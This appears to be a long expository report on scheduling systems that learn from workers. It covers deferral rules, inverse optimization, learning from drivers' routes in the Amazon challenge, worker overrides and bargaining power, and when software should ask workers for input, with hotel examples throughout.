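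Most workplaces have too few records to estimate each worker's accuracy well. Suppose the software is right 85% of the time about some kind of decision and a worker is right 90% of the time. With 100 recorded decisions by each, the five-point difference could easily be due to chance. Distinguishing it from chance fairly reliably would take roughly 350 decisions by each. A hotel with 40 attendants and 20 kinds of decisions would need that many for each attendant and each kind, or 280,000 recorded decisions by attendants alone.

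The usual method for training a system to defer to several experts needs every expert's answer to every past case, so 40 hotel attendants judging 1,000 cases would have to give 40,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes asking only some of the experts about each case. Asking three attendants about each case would require 3,000 answers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also addresses the shortage of expert data.

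Madras and colleagues suggest pooling data from many people, because people's decisions tend to follow common patterns. That may be the most practical option for a hotel. The software would learn that attendants as a group do better than it does on rooms with staying guests, and adjust for individuals only after collecting many more records. The drawback is that it would at first defer to newcomers as much as to veterans.

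### Why a learned rule can't replace overrides

More records would make these estimates more accurate, but the deferral rule's main limitation would still be that it can use only recorded features. It can learn that attendants tend to know more than the software about certain rooms, but not that a particular attendant has just seen the guest in 304 leave with a suitcase.

In another invented kind of decision, the worker notices something decisive on one morning in five. The hotel doesn't record it, and the software's records look the same every morning.

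| Mornings | Share of mornings | Software right | Worker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker has noticed something decisive | 20% | 30% | 98% |
| All others | 80% | 92.5% | 63% |
| **Average** | **100%** | **80%** | **70%** |

The software is right more often on average than the worker, so the best rule it can learn is never to defer, which gets 80% of the decisions right. If the worker can override the software and does so only on the mornings when she has noticed something, 93.6% are right. No amount of data on past mornings would let the software match this, because nothing in its records distinguishes the mornings when she noticed something from the rest.

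In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that a deferral rule has to be accurate enough to tell where the person does better and where the model does. The more expert the person is, the finer the distinctions the rule has to make. They conclude that the rule can't meet this requirement when the person relies on information the system can't observe.

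This gives an employer a reason to allow overrides even where the software has correctly learned that it usually does better than the workers. A rule for when to defer can reduce the number of overrides workers have to make, but some will still be needed. If an employer relied on the rule instead of allowing overrides, and enforced every decision the rule didn't leave to workers, it would lose the worker's knowledge on the mornings in the first row.

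The benefit depends on workers recognizing when they know something useful. If the worker in the example also overrode the software on half of the other mornings, 81.8% of the decisions would be right, barely better than the software alone. If she overrode it every morning, the figure would fall to 70%.

Workers have blind spots too. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse arrangement, in which a person decides when to hand a decision to a machine. The person has to treat all cases that look alike to her the same way, even if the machine could tell them apart.

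Greenwood and colleagues also find that the machine that works best alone may not work best with people. A machine that works with people should do well on the cases they hand over to it, even if it gets worse at the rest. If attendants reliably take over whenever linen is late, a hotel should tune its scheduler for mornings when the linen arrives on time.

Recording more facts, such as linen deliveries, narrows the gap between the software's information and the worker's. The software can also prompt the worker for a missing fact and then decide. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that this can be more accurate than deferring to the worker.

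### No live test in task scheduling found

There appears to be no published test of learning to defer in live task scheduling. CoMatch comes closest because it assigned people to time slots, but its hospital was fictional and its schedulers were online volunteers paid for a short study. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025), a review of the wider field, offers no common basis for comparing how such systems perform over long periods of real use.

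Most of the other evidence comes from stored datasets. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers. Wu and colleagues used some real answers, including people's labels for blurry or noisy images, but those people had answered before any deferral system existed. The results of such tests apply to real use only if people are just as accurate when the software chooses their cases.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that this assumption can be wrong. They first showed that deferral methods tend to defer whichever type of case was rare in the training data. On a set of chest X-rays, three methods deferred about a tenth of all cases, but between 38% and 48% of those with the rarer diagnosis. The researchers then asked 226 people to each classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who received mostly one type were less accurate on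 that type than people who received a more even mixture. The most likely explanation is that people expected a mixture and began to doubt their correct answers when the same answer kept coming up.

Something similar could happen to an attendant whose app leaves her only the unusual rooms. She might start to doubt herself when she correctly judges that a fifth room in a row needs an hour. Her past accuracy on an ordinary mix of rooms would then overstate her accuracy under the new rule, so the hotel would have to measure it again after switching the rule on.

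## How can a scheduler learn from overrides and past practice?

Besides deferring to workers, a scheduler can use records of their choices to improve its own. If a supervisor keeps moving the same two rooms next to each other, the software could learn to put them together from the start. Alibaba's algorithm did something similar by prescribing larger boxes where packers were likely to choose them. Other methods go further and try to reproduce how experienced people plan.

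### Working backward from schedules to costs

An ordinary scheduler uses given costs to find the schedule with the lowest total cost. Inverse optimization works out those costs from schedules that an expert chose, by looking for values that would have given the expert's schedules the lowest total cost.

In an invented example, a hotel wants to know how its best supervisor weighs guests' waiting time against attendants' changes of floor. Each minute of waiting adds a penalty of 1 and each floor change adds an unknown penalty *k*, so an order of rooms with *W* minutes of waiting and *F* floor changes has a total penalty of *W* + *kF*. On each of three days, the supervisor chose between two possible orders.

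| Day | Order chosen | Order rejected | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 floor changes, 30 min waiting | 4 floor changes, 10 min waiting | *k* is at least 10 |
| Tuesday | 3 floor changes, 30 min waiting | 1 floor change, 70 min waiting | *k* is at most 20 |
| Wednesday | 2 floor changes, 40 min waiting | 3 floor changes, 25 min waiting | *k* is at least 15 |

On Monday, the chosen order had a penalty of 30 + 2*k* and the rejected one 10 + 4*k*, so the supervisor's choice had no higher a penalty only if *k* was at least 10. The choices on all three days make sense if a floor change is as bad as 15 to 20 minutes of waiting. The hotel could set *k* in its scheduler to a value in that range.

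Experts aren't perfectly consistent. Suppose that on Thursday the supervisor accepts four floor changes and 16 minutes of waiting, when two changes and 40 minutes were possible. That choice makes sense only if *k* is at most 12, so no value fits all four days. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) handles this by measuring how far each chosen schedule's penalty is above the lowest available, then finding the weights, such as *k*, that make these gaps as small as possible overall. In the hotel example, the best *k* is 12. Wednesday's order then has a penalty 3 higher than its alternative, and the other three orders have penalties no higher than theirs.

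A real schedule has too many alternatives to list them all, so the researchers' algorithm guesses the costs, finds the lowest-cost schedule under that guess and compares it with the expert's. If the expert's schedule costs more, the algorithm adds that comparison to its list and guesses again. It stops when it finds no schedule that costs less than the expert's under the current guess.

A model that infers an expert's goals from past decisions can badly misjudge them if the analyst leaves out something the expert cared about. Holani and colleagues simulated a planner who sought the highest return but never made more than five products at any plant. A model without that limit gave equal weight to three possible goals, so it didn't show which one the planner was pursuing. When the analysis also included possible rules limiting the number of products, the model found the limit of five and gave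 the planner's real goal almost 49 times the weight of either alternative.

The hotel could make the same mistake. If the supervisor kept attendants off the fourth floor on Monday because the linen was late, the method would wrongly attribute her choice to the inconvenience of changing floors.

### Learning from each choice

Apprenticeship scheduling learns from individual decisions instead of whole schedules. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, which also produced the advice in the labor-ward experiment.

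Suppose an attendant could clean room 301, 304 or 402 next and chooses 304. The software records two comparisons, 304 over 301 and 304 over 402, but none between 301 and 402. For each comparison, it stores the differences between the two rooms, such as how much sooner the next guest arrives or how much farther away the room is, along with facts about the whole situation, such as how many attendants are idle. If she chooses the order for eight rooms, the software records 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 comparisons, so a few days can provide a lot of data.

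The software then trains a model to predict which of any two tasks the expert would do first. To make a new decision, it compares every pair of available tasks and picks the task the model most often puts first. A second model predicts whether the expert would start that task now or wait, since waiting is sometimes right.

Gombolay and colleagues first tested this on an artificial expert that followed known rules to schedule 20 tasks for two workers. The software picked the right task 95% of the time and predicted 96% of the moments when the expert would schedule nothing. With some tuning, it was still right at least 90% of the time after learning from only 15 schedules in which the expert made a random mistake on one decision in five.

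Random mistakes are easier for a scheduler to handle than consistent ones because they tend to cancel out. If a supervisor always underestimates the same attendant, more records only reinforce that mistake in what the software learns.

The method also needs experts to say which facts matter. The researchers consider this reasonable because earlier studies found that experts can usually name what they consider, even if they can't explain how they weigh it. The method is therefore well suited to this kind of tacit judgment. For example, an attendant may know that she considers the guest's arrival, the distance and the state of the room, but not how she combines them. The hotel still has to record the state of the room for the method to use it.

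Imitation alone would rarely produce a scheduler much better than the people it imitates. Gombolay and colleagues therefore also used the imitated schedule as a first draft for an optimizer, in a game about defending a ship against missiles. The combination found much better solutions than human experts, up to 9.5 times faster than optimization without the draft. This works when the objective is reliable, as it is in a game with a score. At a hotel whose objective ignores floor changes, an optimizer could remove exactly what the software had learned from the attendants.

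### Counting which stop follows which

Delivery companies often have years of old routes but no written explanations for them. Canoy and Guns (2019), in *Vehicle routing by learning from historical solutions*, use a simple method that counts how often one stop follows another. They worked with a small transport company whose planners either heavily changed the routes their software proposed or adapted an old plan.

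Suppose a company has a depot and four customers: a bakery, a school, a pharmacy and a hotel. In ten past routes, the van went from the bakery to the school seven times, to the pharmacy three times and never straight to the hotel. The plain estimate of the probability that the school comes next is 7/10. The same formula would rule out the hotel by giving it a probability of zero, so the method adds a small number, say 1, to the count for each of the five locations. The probabilities become 8/15 for the school, 4/15 for the pharmacy and 1/15 for the hotel.

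The method then turns each probability *p* into a weight, −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the weights are 0.63 for the school, 1.32 for the pharmacy and 2.71 for the hotel. Adding these weights along a route is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the route with the lowest total is the most likely one. A company can therefore keep its existing routing software and replace the distances with these weights.

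New customers have no history, so Canoy and Guns mix in probabilities based on distance. They also tried giving more weight to recent days, or to days with similar customers. Their routes came closer to the planners' than routes based on distance alone, even when the set of customers changed. *Learn-n-Route* (Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to preferences that change over time and to choices that depend on the last two stops rather than one.

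### The Amazon routing challenge

The largest public test of learning from drivers was the 2021 Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, run by Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Amazon's drivers often departed from the routes its software computed, and the company said these drivers knew which roads were hard to navigate, where to park and which stops went well together. Teams had to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 teams entered and 48 qualified for the final round.

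In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) describe the data and their winning entry. Amazon released 6,112 routes from 17 American depots, averaging 148 stops each. The data included estimated travel times, package sizes, delivery windows and the zone of each stop. Amazon also rated each route as high, medium or low quality, without saying why. It tested the entries on 3,072 routes that the teams hadn't seen.

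The score measured how far a predicted route was from the driver's, based on the order of the stops and the travel time between them. A perfect match scored zero. The winners used a program that searches for short routes and added penalties for breaking patterns they had found in the drivers' routes. Preparing the model took 109 seconds of the 12 hours allowed.

The table shows how much each pattern helped on 1,107 high-quality routes from the released data, in a version of the program that the winners improved after the contest.

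| Predicted route | Score |
|---|---|
| Stops in random order | 0.915 |
| Quickest route | 0.070 |
| Quickest route that finishes each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| The same, with the order of zones predicted from past routes and zone codes | 0.020 |
| The same, with the driver's actual order of zones | 0.005 |

The teams could therefore predict mainly the order of the zones. Drivers tended to finish one zone before starting the next, and to sweep back and forth through neighboring zones. To predict the order for a new route, the program looked for the past route from the same depot that shared the most zones with it, giving extra weight to routes Amazon had rated highly.

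Cook and colleagues scored 0.0248 on the hidden routes and won $100,000. The second and third teams, which scored 0.0353 and 0.0391, also kept the stops in each zone together.

### What the drivers' routes revealed

By Amazon's estimated travel times, the drivers' order on the 1,107 routes took 12.9% (about 23 minutes) longer than the quickest order. Finishing each zone before starting the next adds 3.5% to the quickest route, which explains only about a quarter of the difference. The rest could come from habit or from things the estimates leave out, such as parking.

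The zone-by-zone pattern in the routes could also come from Amazon. The company defined the zones, and its software proposed the routes that drivers started from. Amazon didn't release those proposals. Cook and colleagues say it is hard to tell how far their program recovered drivers' behavior and how far it recovered Amazon's planning. Warehouse sorting and van loading can also restrict a route. A driver whose packages are stacked by zone has good reason to deliver them by zone, regardless of what the driver knows about the streets.

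The data contained little of the local knowledge Amazon had mentioned. Few stops or streets appeared on more than one route, so the winners couldn't learn much about any one address. A company with years of deliveries to the same streets could learn more, and the winning program can handle rules about single stops.

A better score also didn't mean a better route. The drivers' routes missed 647 delivery windows by Amazon's estimates. When the winners made their best model meet the windows, its score got worse, from about 0.020 to 0.021. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the challenge left out the total cost of a route, one of the industry's main concerns. The contest tested prediction well, but a company would also need to know whether drivers who received the predicted routes finished sooner, changed them less or had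 fewer accidents.

Later work hasn't clearly improved on the winners. In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023), Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues learned the costs of moving between zones and scored 0.0302, which would have come second. They could train a good model in minutes by using part of the data and an approximate solver. Holani and colleagues scored 0.0533 in 2026, behind the top three of 2021, but their model is easier to inspect because it gives an explicit reward for staying within a block of zones. Without those rewards, its score worsened to 0.0571 and it crossed between blocks much more often than the drivers did.

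### Building worker profiles from feedback

Some newer systems try to learn about the workers as well as the work. StaffPro (Maritan, 2025) is an agent built on a large language model that assigns tasks and keeps a profile of each worker's skills and preferences. A conventional scheduler enforces the hard constraints, such as deadlines and working hours. The language model evaluates what is hard to put in a formula, such as whether a consultant's skills suit a project described in ordinary prose.

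Workers can accept or reject a proposed task and explain why, and supervisors review the refusals. A language model turns each comment into a rating, such as "advanced" for supply chain management, and records who gave it. The system then averages the ratings, giving more weight to recent ones and to those from people whose judgment the supervisors trust. If a rating lost 10% of its weight each month, for example, a ten-month-old rating would count about a third as much as a new one.

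Maritan tested StaffPro only in a simulation with 20 imaginary consultants, and a language model wrote most of their feedback. The profiles became more accurate over time and the assignments improved, but errors remained because the simulated colleagues had lasting biases about one another. Averaging a hundred ratings from a colleague who always rates someone two levels too low doesn't correct the error. The errors fell sharply only after Maritan removed the biases from the feedback, which no employer can do.

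The simulation also left out the hardest part of learning from overrides, because it didn't include workers' requests for changes and always accepted the first feasible schedule. StaffPro assumes workers are honest about their preferences, but someone who says they dislike late meetings may simply want to leave early. In a real firm, what they say would affect what work they got.

*Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real workplace. Its system assigns car-part orders to machines, then assigns workers using data on their preferences, experience, resilience and medical restrictions. Automotive industry experts tried it in 16 test sessions and rated both steps as effective. They said the objective should discourage finishing orders too early and moving workers around too much. This feedback is useful, but it came from test sessions,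 not from workers overriding the system during a shift. The system also takes workers' preferences as inputs instead of inferring them from what workers do.

### Habit, favoritism and self-interest

All these methods can copy choices made for bad reasons as easily as those made for good ones. A program that counts transitions treats an old plan reused a hundred times as a hundred decisions, even though the planners made only one. The software may also keep a detour after the customer who made it necessary has closed. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) cites research showing that drivers tend to follow routes they use often, even when others are shorter or quicker. A familiar route may still be worth keeping if the driver makes fewer mistakes on it, but counting how often it is chosen can't show that.

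A scheduler can also learn favoritism from past schedules. Suppose a supervisor always gives a friend the lightest rooms. Inverse optimization would assign a high penalty to giving that attendant heavy rooms, and the scheduler would keep favoring the friend after the supervisor had left. Holani and colleagues simulated a shift planner who, for a legitimate reason, kept one of five workers off late shifts only when demand was low, and the method recovered the general pattern. An employer could check the learned weights for favoritism, since a weight specific to one worker should have an explanation. The favoritism might be harder to find in a neural network trained on the same schedules.

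A scheduler trained on overrides can also treat workers' self-interest as knowledge about the work. When an Amazon picker logs out to escape a spread-out route, the log records an experienced worker rejecting an assignment. A scheduler trained on that record might keep postponing such routes. Designers should include the extra walking in the scheduler's objective as a burden on workers, rather than train the scheduler to treat the logout as evidence about the fastest way to fill orders.

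Workers may also change what they do once they know the software learns from it. For example, an attendant who always leaves the far wing until last may be trying to get the scheduler to assign it to somebody else.

One partial remedy is to learn mainly from choices that turned out well. The winning team in the Amazon challenge did a rough version of this by giving highly rated past routes twice the weight of poor ones when looking for a pattern to follow. But Amazon didn't say what its ratings measured, and a route can turn out well because traffic was light. An employer could also leave names out of the training data and ask workers to review the learned rules before the scheduler uses them. Workers can discuss a rule such as "finish the floor first" much more easily than a table of ten thousand transition costs.

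### Silence and enforced schedules

The software may count an assignment that a worker leaves unchanged as approved. Suppose attendants at one hotel disagree with 30% of their assignments but dare to change only one in six of those, so they override 5% of all assignments. At another hotel, attendants disagree with 10% and change all of them. Software that counts unchanged assignments as approved would rate the first hotel's schedules as better, although its attendants disagree three times as often.

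The attendants who were afraid to use a reject button were in the same position as the first hotel. Where overriding is risky or takes effort, an employer should therefore treat an unchanged assignment as only weak evidence that workers agree with it.

Apprenticeship scheduling has a related weakness, because it counts every task the person didn't choose as one the person ranked lower. That is wrong if the app showed only one room at a time, or if the other rooms were on a floor with no linen. The software should compare a choice only with the options the worker could see and was free to take. In StaffPro's simulation, some workers' preferences for certain types of task stayed unknown even after thousands of tasks, because the system had never offered them those types.

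The problem gets worse when an employer blocks overrides, as Amazon's planning documents proposed for its staffing software. The log then contains only the software's own schedules. Inverse optimization would just recover the costs that the software already uses, but the close match would look like success.

Giving more weight to recent days makes the software learn from its own routes sooner. Suppose a company has 200 days of records and enforced the software's routes on the last 100. If each day's weight rises steadily with its date, as in one of the schemes Canoy and Guns tried, those 100 days get about 75% of the total weight, so the software would learn mostly from its own routes. The company could avoid this by marking which routes people chose freely and training only on those, but those records would get older every year.

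Workers can lose the skill as well. An attendant hired after the hotel starts enforcing the order never practices choosing one, and a veteran who hasn't planned a floor for three years may have forgotten what used to work. If the hotel then lifts enforcement to collect new examples, the software may learn beginners' mistakes from the first few weeks. Letting workers choose the order on some floors or shifts throughout would preserve both the skill and the data. The hotel would lose any time the software would have saved there, but that loss is probably small where attendants choose well.

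### Who benefits from captured knowledge?

Employers wanted to capture workers' knowledge long before they had software for it. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the engineer Frederick Taylor proposed that managers gather workmen's traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules. Harry Braverman made the classic objection in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), arguing that workers become cheaper and easier to control once managers hold the knowledge and do the planning.

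One objection to schedulers that learn from experienced workers is that they can weaken those workers' bargaining power. An attendant with 24 years' experience can bargain partly because the hotel would struggle without her. If the software learns to sequence rooms as she does, the hotel can give her sequence to a new hire at a lower wage. Some researchers have similar aims, though they don't mention lower wages. Holani and colleagues say that models of expert decisions could help train novices and might eventually allow fully autonomous systems that perform as well as the experts. Gombolay and colleagues want to spread expertise faster than one-to-one apprenticeship allows.

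Evidence from customer support suggests that software can transfer skilled workers' knowledge to others. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant that had learned from customer-support conversations. It raised agents' productivity by 15% on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents improved most, while the best gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. This is consistent with the assistant passing on what the best agents knew. The study doesn't show that the best agents' pay fell as a result, but they might reasonably ask what they got in return for their knowledge.

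One reply is that workers gain too. A scheduler that has learned to finish a floor before moving on spares every attendant some walking, even the veterans, and new attendants struggle less. This is a good argument for learning such rules, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money saved. If the hotel uses the time saved to assign a fifteenth room, the attendants who taught the software this rule end up with more work.

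A veteran can still tell the hotel what the software has no record of, such as that a guest has just left. This protects her only as far as the hotel values such daily observations, which a newcomer in the same corridor could also make. The knowledge she built over 24 years is more at risk than what she learns each morning.

A third reply is to pay workers for their knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should compensate workers for the data that train these systems. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues propose treating people's data as work that deserves pay, and suggest that people could organize to bargain over it. Individual payments would be hard to calculate for a scheduler, because a rule such as "finish the floor first" comes from hundreds of attendants. A collective agreement is more practical. It could share the savings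 through wages or lighter quotas and, for a set period, bar the employer from using the learned model to raise workloads or cut jobs.

Workers also have some power before the software learns anything. They can keep their best methods to themselves, override only when they must, or give the safest reason on the form. An employer that wants honest overrides therefore has its own reason to agree with workers on how it will use them before collecting any.

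## When should a scheduler ask the worker first?

An employer can also collect workers' knowledge before the software makes a schedule. If the app asks a housekeeper whether any room is in a bad state and the scheduler plans around her answer, she has less reason to override the schedule. But every question takes time, and most answers don't change the schedule.

An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency suggests that less work can get finished on time when software assigns it without workers' input. The agency randomly chose which legal analysts would get their cases from an algorithm and which would continue to get them from managers. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tracked 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Analysts who got their cases from managers finished about 40% of them on time, and the rate was about five percentage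 points lower for those who got them from the algorithm. Managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm had no data on who wrote well or knew an industry, and the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the analysts on the algorithm's lists.

The algorithm also evened out workloads, which may explain part of the loss. Still, a manager would probably have needed only a minute or two to rate an analyst's ability to handle complex cases, and about 100 ratings would have covered more than 1,400 assignments, though the experiment didn't test this.

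### What an answer is worth

An answer is valuable only if it leads to a better decision. Ronald Howard, an American engineer, worked out the general rule in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Let *U*(*d*) be how well plan *d* turns out and *P*(*a*) the probability of answer *a*. The value of asking is

Σ *P*(*a*) · max E[*U*(*d*) | *a*] − max E[*U*(*d*)],

where E means the expected result and max means choosing the best plan. The first part is the average result when the scheduler picks the best plan after each possible answer. The second is the result of the best plan without asking. The difference is zero if the scheduler would choose the same plan whatever the answer.

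Often only one answer would change the plan. If that answer has probability *q* and the new plan is better by *G*, the scheduler should ask when *qG* is greater than *c*, the loss caused by asking.

In the eight-room example, suppose the hotel has improved the scheduler to finish the third floor before starting the fourth. On the fourth floor it still follows checkout order: 401, 402, 404, 403. Room 404 takes 60 minutes, so guests wait 50 minutes in total. If the app asks at 9:00, "Is any room much worse than usual?", and the housekeeper names 404, the scheduler can move that room to the end, cutting the total wait by 10 minutes, to 40.

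Most mornings there is no such room. If the answer leads to a change like this on one morning in five, asking saves an average of two minutes a day. Suppose answering takes half a minute. The housekeeper loses half a minute and the guest in the last room waits half a minute longer, so if the hotel values their time equally, asking uses up one minute and the net saving is one minute a day. If the answer changed the plan on fewer than one morning in ten, asking would take more time than it saved.

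Now suppose the app asks the same question forty times a day. The housekeeper spends 20 minutes answering and the last guest waits 20 minutes longer, for a total of 40 minutes. The benefit stays close to two minutes because the first answer already identified the soiled room, so the hotel loses about 38 minutes a day overall.

The software can ask fewer questions by asking only when trouble is likely. Suppose a quarter of mornings follow a wedding or a festival, and the worker's answer changes the plan on half of those mornings but on only a tenth of the others. Asking only after these events gains four minutes each time, or an average of one minute a day. Asking every morning would gain the same amount of time but take four times as many questions.

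The value of asking also depends on what the hotel can do with the answer. If a colleague has a free hour before 1:00 and takes over room 404, nobody waits, so the answer saves 50 minutes instead of 10. If the housekeeper may choose her own order, she can leave 404 until last without telling anyone. Asking her is then useful only if other people can act on the answer, such as by sending help or warning the guest.

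Asking about the linen is far more valuable. If the scheduler would otherwise start on the fourth floor, learning that the linen is late saves 290 minutes of waiting in the example, and 210 even if every room takes the usual half hour. If the linen were late one morning in fifty, asking every morning would therefore save more than four minutes a day on average. The app could also ask only the houseman who delivers the linen instead of every attendant.

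### What to ask for

A question can ask for a fact, an estimate, a choice between two plans, or the reason for an override.

| Request | Example | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Has the linen arrived? | Things a worker can see and state | Someone has to think of the question |
| An estimate | How long will 404 take? | Skill whose result is a number | People may guess consistently too high or low |
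| A choice between plans | Clean 404 last, or 403? | Judgment that weighs several things at once | The worker may choose the easier plan |
| A reason | Why did you skip 303? | Facts nobody thought to ask about | The worker may give the safest reason |

Asking for an estimate or a choice works well when knowledge is hard to put into words, because the worker reports only the result of a judgment. Choosing between plans is easier than estimating, since the worker only has to recognize the better one, but the scheduler learns little from each choice. In the earlier example of learning a supervisor's priorities, the penalty for a floor change could still be anywhere between 15 and 20 minutes after three choices. Asking for a reason works least well, because a worker acting on tacit judgment may have to invent one.

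A scheduler needs to ask workers about their lasting preferences only occasionally. Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, designed a system that assigns error checks to financial analysts, considering both how quickly each analyst works and which types of task they find satisfying. Their method doesn't need continuous feedback on well-being, which they note is hard to get. They report results only on simulated data, though they based the data on conditions at a real asset manager.

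### A yes or no, or an amount?

A worker can report that something unusual is happening or estimate how much it will matter. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, compared these two kinds of input in sales forecasting. In their new method, Human-Guided Learning, the person says only whether a special event, such as a promotion, is coming, and the software estimates its effect from past events. In a hotel, an attendant would tick a box for a badly soiled room. If ticked rooms had taken 25 minutes longer than others on average, the scheduler would add 25 minutes for that room.

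The alternative, Integrative Judgment Learning, asks for an amount but lets the software decide how much weight to give it. If attendants' estimates of extra time had usually been twice too high, the scheduler would add 20 minutes when an attendant said 40. Both methods fit the same equation to past data:

forecast = *α*₀ + *α*₁*S* + *α*₂*J*.

Here *S* is the software's forecast. *J* is 1 or 0 in Human-Guided Learning and the person's amount in the other method. The software recalculates the weights after every period.

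In the main experiment described in a patent application, *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), 353 people each made 30 forecasts of demand for a product. Demand rose steadily apart from occasional jumps. The software's forecast followed the trend exactly but ignored the jumps, while a message warned participants before each jump.

The researchers compared errors in the periods when demand jumped, on a scale where 1 is the typical error from assuming demand won't change. People who adjusted the software's forecast themselves had an average error of 0.38. Both learning methods had an error of 0.31, so a yes-or-no answer was as useful as an amount.

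In a noisier version with 95 people, asking for an amount gave the lowest error, at 0.47, compared with 0.60 for a yes or no and 0.89 when people adjusted the forecast. The jumps ranged from 35 to 95 units, rather than 35 to 47 as before, which may explain the difference from the earlier result. A yes or no would be the same for a stained carpet and a flooded bathroom, so a hotel whose problems vary this much should ask for an estimate.

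Brau and colleagues also analyzed 30 weeks of forecasts from a large retailer in 2020. Planners could change a machine-learning forecast but had to choose a reason, such as weather or a discount. Their changes increased the average error from 1.02 to 1.04. When the researchers put the same changes through either learning method, the error fell to 0.96. The planners evidently knew something useful but were poor at turning it into a number.

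For the two most common reasons, discounts and stock that existed only in the records, asking workers for a yes or no worked better than asking them for an amount. These were also the reasons for which the software had the most past cases to learn from.

The researchers calculated the retailer's improved forecasts afterward, so the planners never worked under either method. According to the University of Arkansas' *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting*, the researchers are now developing a tool for firms. Real use could change people's answers. If a tick always brought extra time, some attendants might tick ordinary rooms. If soiled rooms took 30 minutes longer but half of the ticked rooms were ordinary, the software would learn to add only 15 minutes, which is too little for a soiled room.

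### From one estimate to a range

A scheduler often needs to know how wrong an estimate could be, and the estimate alone doesn't show this. Flicker's FIND method works out the range of possible error from inventory managers' past forecasts. *Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms* applies it to the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much to stock before knowing demand. People struggle to work out the best order even when they have a good idea of demand.

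A simplified hotel example shows why the range matters. Suppose an attendant has said "an hour" about ten earlier rooms, which took 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 90 minutes. She now says it about room 404, and the front desk has to promise the guest a time. If each minute of lateness is three times as bad as a minute when the room is ready but empty, the hotel should allow enough time to be punctual at least three times in four. That means 70 minutes, because eight of the ten rooms took no longer, and the attendant doesn't have to do the calculation herself.

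FIND worked as well when participants judged demand from images, colors and tones as when they had numbers, so it may also work for tacit judgment. But a hotel would need a record of past estimates, which could take a long time to build because one attendant may say "an hour" only a few times a month.

People's estimates can help most with new work, for which the software has no history. *Predictably Unpredictable?* used data from Canyon Bicycles to forecast demand for new products. Machine learning alone had a 24% lower error than experts' forecasts, and adding those forecasts to the model reduced the error by a further 14%. A hotel opening a new wing could likewise combine attendants' estimates with cleaning times from similar rooms.

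### Workers who ignored the vending-machine algorithm

Asking workers may also make them more willing to follow the software. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) tested this at a company with drink vending machines around Tokyo. Each week an algorithm recommended which drinks to stock in each machine, then learned from the sales. It increased revenue in simulations but not in the field, because on average the workers didn't follow it. They had a financial incentive to raise sales but said the main obstacle was the extra work, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's business school (HKUST, 2022).

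Kawaguchi also asked workers to forecast sales of new products and used their forecasts as the algorithm's starting point. This made the workers more willing to follow its advice, although a later summary, HKUST (2023), calls the effect slight. High-performing workers had been especially likely to ignore the algorithm, but they were more likely than others to follow it once it included their forecasts. Including forecasts also had a larger effect on more experienced workers.

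Workers may have followed this version because their forecasts improved the advice, or because they liked having a say. The reason matters to employers because asking for forecasts and then not using them in the plan might win some cooperation at first, but workers would eventually notice.

The experiment also shows that asking workers first has limits. Filling out a forecast form doesn't reduce the effort of restocking a machine with different drinks. Workers who used the algorithm tended to avoid it on high-traffic machines, where a mistake would lose more sales but a good recommendation would gain more. If housekeepers reject a route because it means pushing a cart across the building, the hotel should shorten the route before it asks for their predictions.

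### Language models as interpreters

Forms can collect only the facts their designers thought of. A language model lets a worker speak freely and can turn what she says into data for the scheduler. An attendant might say, "404's a disaster, give me an hour, and there's no linen up here till half ten." The model would set the cleaning time for room 404 to 60 minutes and block work on the fourth floor until 10:30. An ordinary optimizer would then recalculate the order of the rooms.

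The model could misinterpret what an attendant says. "Half ten" means 10:30 in British English, but the equivalent phrase in German means 9:30. An error of an hour would send the attendant to a floor without linen. The app should show her the constraint in plain words and let her correct it before the schedule changes. The model also has to distinguish constraints from preferences. If an attendant says she would rather not clean room 404 before lunch, treating that preference as a constraint could delay a guest.

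The best recent evidence on combining language models, optimization and people comes from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which 69 volunteers in a classroom played a game of ordering stock for a shop. A standard formula calculated an order from past demand. In some rounds a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, could change that order using context such as the season and the type of product. The score was profit as a share of the most a shop could earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

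| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| The formula decides | 0.376 |
| A person decides, with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| The language model decides, with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| The same, with written guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person decides, with advice from both | 0.534 |

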